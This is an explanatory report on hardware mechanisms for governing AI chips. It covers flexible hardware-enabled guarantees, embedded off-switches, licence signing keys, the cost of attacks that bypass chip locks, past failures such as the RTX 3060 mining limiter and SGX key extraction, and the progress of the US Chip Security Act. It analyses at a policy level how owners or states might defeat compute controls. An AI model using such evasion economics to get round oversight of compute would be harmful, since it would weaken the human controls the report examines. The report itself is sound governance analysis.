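Offline licensing and the fixed set each build one kind of rule into the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let the authorities decide the rules later. The concept came from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) says that nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

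Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the device in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign them. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secret keys and can also blow fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently. This circuit is self-contained, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

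The encryption, signing and attestation come from trusted computing, and the processor could be based on existing open-source root-of-trust designs. The main additions are the self-erasing enclosure and the processor's ability to interpret and restrict the AI chip's work.

One rule might cap the size of a training run. Each guarantee processor would issue a signed receipt for its share of the computing, and other processors would combine the receipts. If three groups of devices contributed 2 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model, the combined receipt would show 9 × 10²⁴. The processors could then certify only that the run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a rival government would learn that the developer had kept to the limit but not the exact figure. The receipts must trace every contribution back to the random starting weights, or a developer could pass off one long run as several short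 ones, which Shavit also had to prevent.

Developers could also use receipts to show what they had not done. If a data centre's receipts account for its entire capacity over a month, including idle time, it had no capacity left for a hidden training run. This method would cover every chip in the data centre, whereas Shavit's inspectors look at a sample.

Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules. An owner might control its own devices, or might accept a rule that it cannot remove for a fixed period, so that others can rely on its promise. Under an international agreement, a change to the rules might need signatures from key states or from a large majority of members. The processor might also block the AI chip unless it received a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would spread security fixes quickly, but whoever signs the updates could stop every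 device by withholding the next one, which is the same power that an operating licence gives its issuer.

Dalrymple had originally hoped to limit that power with rules that would restrict all future rules, so that no update could make a device report to the authorities. The devices would enforce everything themselves, and no government would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because it would require a precise definition of a "backdoor" and a permanent layer of flawless firmware to enforce the restriction. Early devices would probably also need physical inspections, and inspectors would need a list of owners and locations. They think the best way to keep the spirit of the original is to use the devices only for verification, with no compulsory updates.

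An agreement that requires many signatures still can't bind states permanently, because a state that makes its own chips could start producing ordinary ones. In a model by Petrie and colleagues, the agreement holds if others would detect a defector quickly enough to keep its chance of winning an AI race to 75% or less, if each side puts the chance of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10% or more, and if victory would be no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. At these limits, staying and defecting are worth about the same. If the agreement is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, defecting is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government that thought the risk of catastrophe was only 2% would value defecting at about 1.10 and have a reason to leave.

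Some rules would also be impossible for any guarantee processor to enforce. For example, a model that searches software for security flaws performs the same computation whether its user intends to fix or exploit them.

### Thousands of small switches

FlexHEG depends on one enclosure and one processor, and an attacker who defeated them might gain control of the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the control over thousands of small "security blocks" within the AI chip. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as sending data left or right at a junction. If a block stops, the chip's results become wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

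Each block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip starts. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce from electrical noise, and the owner passes it to the authoriser, which signs it and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation until it needs another licence. This reverses remote attestation, because the authoriser signs the nonce and the block needs only a public key wired into the silicon. An attacker who read every circuit on the chip would find no secret that could be used to forge a licence.

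The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random-number generator can add as few as 70. Petrie therefore estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The administrative load is larger. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, for a total of two billion licences a day. Software could handle the requests, but a long failure of the licensing service would stop lawful users too, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days. If the authoriser lost every copy of its signing keys, the chips would never work again. Because the public key is wired in, transferring authority to a different key under a later treaty would require replacing the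 chips. The blocks only permit or prevent operation, so they can't apply a rule about model size or training data.

### What exists in late 2026

Chipmakers sell many of the parts but none of the complete systems. In April 2026 Ansari classed flexHEG, embedded off-switches and on-chip metering as plausible ideas without working prototypes, and ranked the fixed set lower, as speculative. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs have narrowed one gap that the flexHEG report noted, but they protect data from outsiders and don't enforce rules on the owner.

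Ansari cites CNAS estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A firmware licence could be introduced much sooner, but it would offer weaker protection against physical attack.

Recent research examines how institutions might use such chips. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model published in August, assumes that a device halts when its licence expires or is used up. It treats custody of the signing key as a basic trust assumption, because whoever holds the key governs the device. The holder might be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must sign together.

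## Would the controls hold against the chip's owner, and who would hold the keys?

A signing key gives a regulator control over a chip only if its owner can't bypass the check. Under export controls or a treaty, the owner might gain a great deal by bypassing it.

### The price of breaking a chip

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) reviewed the RAND and CNAS proposals and found them very similar in design and enforcement to the DRM that publishers use. CNAS had cited the iPhone as evidence that such protection can work, and Rohlf agrees that the part of the phone that guards its keys has largely held up in recent years. But breaking an iPhone's restrictions does far less damage than breaking an export control, and Rohlf expects attackers to invest much more in the latter. A state could buy many of the chips to experiment on, study their firmware and try to steal the source code from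 the engineers who wrote it. Rohlf therefore argues that designers should assume an adversary will find and exploit any flaw.

No complex product is free of flaws, so much depends on what each one costs to exploit. Rohlf's test is whether the cost of an attack rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. The total is

cost of the attack = cost of developing it + (cost per chip × number of chips)

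A bug in firmware that every chip shares is expensive to find but almost free to reuse. If each chip instead has its own key, which the attacker has to extract with special equipment, most of the total cost comes from repeating the extraction on every chip. The hypothetical figures below show the difference for an owner with 10,000 locked chips.

| Hypothetical cost | One flaw shared by all chips | A separate attack on each chip |
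|---|---|---|
| Developing the attack | $20 million | $5 million |
| Applying it to one chip | $10 | $20,000 |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $20.1 million | $205 million |
| Average per chip | $2,010 | $20,500 |

If unlocking a chip were worth $15,000 to the owner, exploiting the shared flaw would bring in $150 million at a cost of $20.1 million, while attacking each chip separately would lose $55 million. The owner would still make a large profit if the shared flaw cost twice as much to find. Unique keys don't guarantee that the attacker would have to break each chip separately, because a bug in the common code that checks those keys would itself be a shared flaw. Rohlf notes that the software inside secure enclaves often has the same kinds of bugs as ordinary software.

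The compulsory updates in CNAS's design would protect chips nobody has hacked yet. But an owner who has already taken control of the module that enforces updates can ignore later ones, and Rohlf doubts that patching will be straightforward when the adversary holds the device.

Rohlf's last objection is that even if the mechanism has no flaws, an adversary will use chips without it unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it. Chips without it include the H100s that smugglers have already moved and any comparable chips that China makes.

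### What happened to earlier locks

In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up Nvidia's gaming cards, so Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's speed at it. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that lifted the limit. It withdrew the file, but copies were already circulating. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most cards with limiters.

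Miners resemble AI-chip smugglers more closely than game cheaters do, because miners earned money from every card they unlocked. Both failures were also cheap to repeat, since a single download worked on many cards. The comparison is imperfect because the limiter had to recognise one type of computation, which is harder than counting down a licence, and because Nvidia was protecting its supply of gaming cards rather than national security.

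Researchers have also repeatedly broken commercial enclaves, from Intel's SGX in 2018 to current Intel and AMD processors in late 2025. They extracted secret keys that could let an unprotected machine pass as a genuine one, even in the checks that support Nvidia's confidential computing. Ansari calls the history of SGX cautionary and notes that confidential-computing systems generally aren't designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A cloud customer may accept that limit because a reputable provider has little to gain from attacking its own servers, but a Verifier can't accept it as easily, because false attestations would undermine location checks, training logs and flexHEG receipts. Petrie's embedded off-switches would be safe from this failure because their blocks contain no secret to extract.

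### How much security is enough?

Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms mostly accept this record but reply that how strong the controls must be depends on the chip's owner. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In the first, the owner has little reason to attack the chip. In the last, the owner doesn't mind being caught, unlike the covert Prover in Shavit's scheme.

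CNAS proposes introducing the controls in stages, each harder to defeat than the last. As an extra precaution, firmware updates could first add an early form of operating licence to chips that exporters already plan to send to places with a high risk of smuggling. The next generation of hardware would be tamper-evident, which CNAS thinks could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips. Full tamper-proofing would come later and reduce the need for inspections. Meanwhile, the US government would pay outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, starting with a public prize for finding them in AI chips already on sale. It would also issue export licences for riskier countries as the protection improved.

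Ansari makes a similar case by distinguishing two kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid licence costs will mostly look for weak firmware or mistakes in the licence check, and existing techniques can in principle stop these attacks. Well-funded groups in permissive countries can also attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. Ansari doubts Petrie's estimate that a security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors if it has to resist attacks of this second kind. Payment cards have to resist them too, and the estimate leaves out the space their protections take up.

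States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips. The more serious danger is a backdoor that a state inserts during design or manufacture. It would be present in a whole production run, which makes it a shared flaw in the terms of the table above.

Ansari therefore argues that imperfect tamper-proofing is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and ensures that tampering by states leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies that second standard to nuclear material. Suppose a state tampers with 500 of its 10,000 chips, each leaves a trace, and inspectors examine 60 chips of their own choosing. The chance that they miss all 500 is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. The more chips the state alters, the more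 it spends and the more likely it is to be caught.

This argument works well for physical attacks under a treaty that allows inspections. It works less well for attacks that exploit a software flaw, which may leave no mark on the package, and it doesn't help with smuggled chips, whose owners will not allow inspections. Export enforcement, the nearest-term use for these mechanisms, is therefore also the one that most needs tamper-proof hardware.

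Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari assessed, the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. They include on-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, and off-switches built into the hardware. The mechanisms ready for use are mostly administrative or work from outside the chip, such as cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. Even inspection is only partly ready. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, judged that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware, were not yet feasible.

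Waiting for the technology to mature is also risky, because governments can require these features only while a few companies in a few allied countries make nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily to end that concentration, and Ansari estimates that developing and deploying the mechanisms could take about as long as the concentration lasts.

### Who can change what the chip allows?

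Better security against the owner also makes the owner more dependent on whoever signs the firmware and licences. A chip with signed firmware accepts any new version the manufacturer has signed, including one that adds restrictions. The issuer of an operating licence can stop a chip by not renewing the licence. A government that can compel the manufacturer or the issuer has the same power, whatever the current firmware does.

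China acted on this worry in 2025. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to meet American export rules for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, although these were proposals for future chips and the H20 was already on sale. It also cited claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one. Outsiders could not easily check, since much of Nvidia's security system is undocumented. Within weeks of the summons, news agencies reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20.

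A few days after the summons, Nvidia published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit any such feature, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Its built-in keys would have let law enforcement read the messages it protected. Security experts warned that others could exploit the same backdoor, and the government abandoned the programme after fierce opposition.

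In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of an AI safety non-profit, defends the American bill of that name, which would require exporters to verify where their AI chips are. It disputes the comparison with Clipper, which needed new hardware and was built to expose private messages, whereas a location check based on message delays needs only a software update. The check estimates where a chip is to within about 50 miles and reveals nothing about the work the chip is doing. The chip would keep working wherever it was. Companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

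The reply is convincing for a location check on its own, but it doesn't cover the more ambitious proposals. An operating licence is a kill switch by design, even if it acts by expiring rather than on command. Like Clipper, it also makes many chips depend on a few keys, so a thief who stole them could unlock smuggled chips. Schoen's Owner Override would return control to the owner, who could then sign a false location.

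Ansari thinks the objection to remote shutdown is political and that engineering alone can't resolve it. Remote shutdown would give a few chip-producing countries, led by the United States, leverage over everyone who buys from them. The IAEA, the usual model for an AI treaty, works with its members' consent and can't switch off a reactor remotely. Several governments could share the power to disable chips, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

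### The Chip Security Act

The bill that the Action Fund defends is the closest any of these ideas has come to becoming American law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, also drafted a version to add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the proposal did not become law that year.

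The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the next defence bill in June 2026 would apply to data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether such a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce could accept several kinds:

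- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed messages between the chip and a landmark server.

Commerce could also approve other methods and set different requirements for different countries or companies, so an exporter might comply without adding anything to the chip. The text does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical hardware changes, or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and certain other conditions were met.

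The clause on kill switches is narrower than its supporters suggest. The Action Fund writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause states only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. It does not ban manufacturers from building a kill switch, and another clause preserves whatever powers Commerce already has under other export laws.

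The bill's deadlines have lengthened and its requirements have loosened since it was introduced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, compares the May 2025 version with the one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The deadline for the first requirements grew from 180 days to a year. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the Act became law in December 2026, those mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. The committee's version also required a rule that companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm, but the June text makes that rule optional for Commerce.

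Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners could prepare for them, whereas Shavit's inspections depend on random selection. The Commerce Department is allowed, but not required, to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, which is the kind of record that random sampling requires.

One provision directly addresses Rohlf's concern by requiring the later assessments to estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms "at-scale". A good estimate would show whether the chips were closer to the first or second column of the table above, but the first assessment could come a year after the initial requirements take effect.

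The committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to the government at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more staff to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

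The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and an original co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

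Foster's account is plausible, because developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s and Nvidia is building its own location software. It is a better answer to the claim that the technology is infeasible than to the claim that it is untested, since nobody has published results from a large fleet of chips whose owners were trying to deceive the system. The Action Fund complains that trade associations want the technology proven worldwide before anyone may require it, which could delay it indefinitely. A limited rollout in countries with a high risk of smuggling would provide some of the missing evidence, and the bill already allows requirements to vary by region.

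Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be checked before they could connect. This would go well beyond verifying location and would strengthen Nvidia's argument that tracking leads to remote control, though the current bill requires no such control.

The Act's immediate future depends on the defence bill. By mid-July, senior senators had included it in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, along with two other measures to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that the senator's office republished. Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate's had stalled, according to MeriTalk.

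Momentum returned in November, after allegations linking Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was moving towards a consensus on limiting chip exports to China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Committee lawmakers wanted the bills in the final defence package, but in early December Congress had not yet passed the package, and the Chip Security Act was not law.
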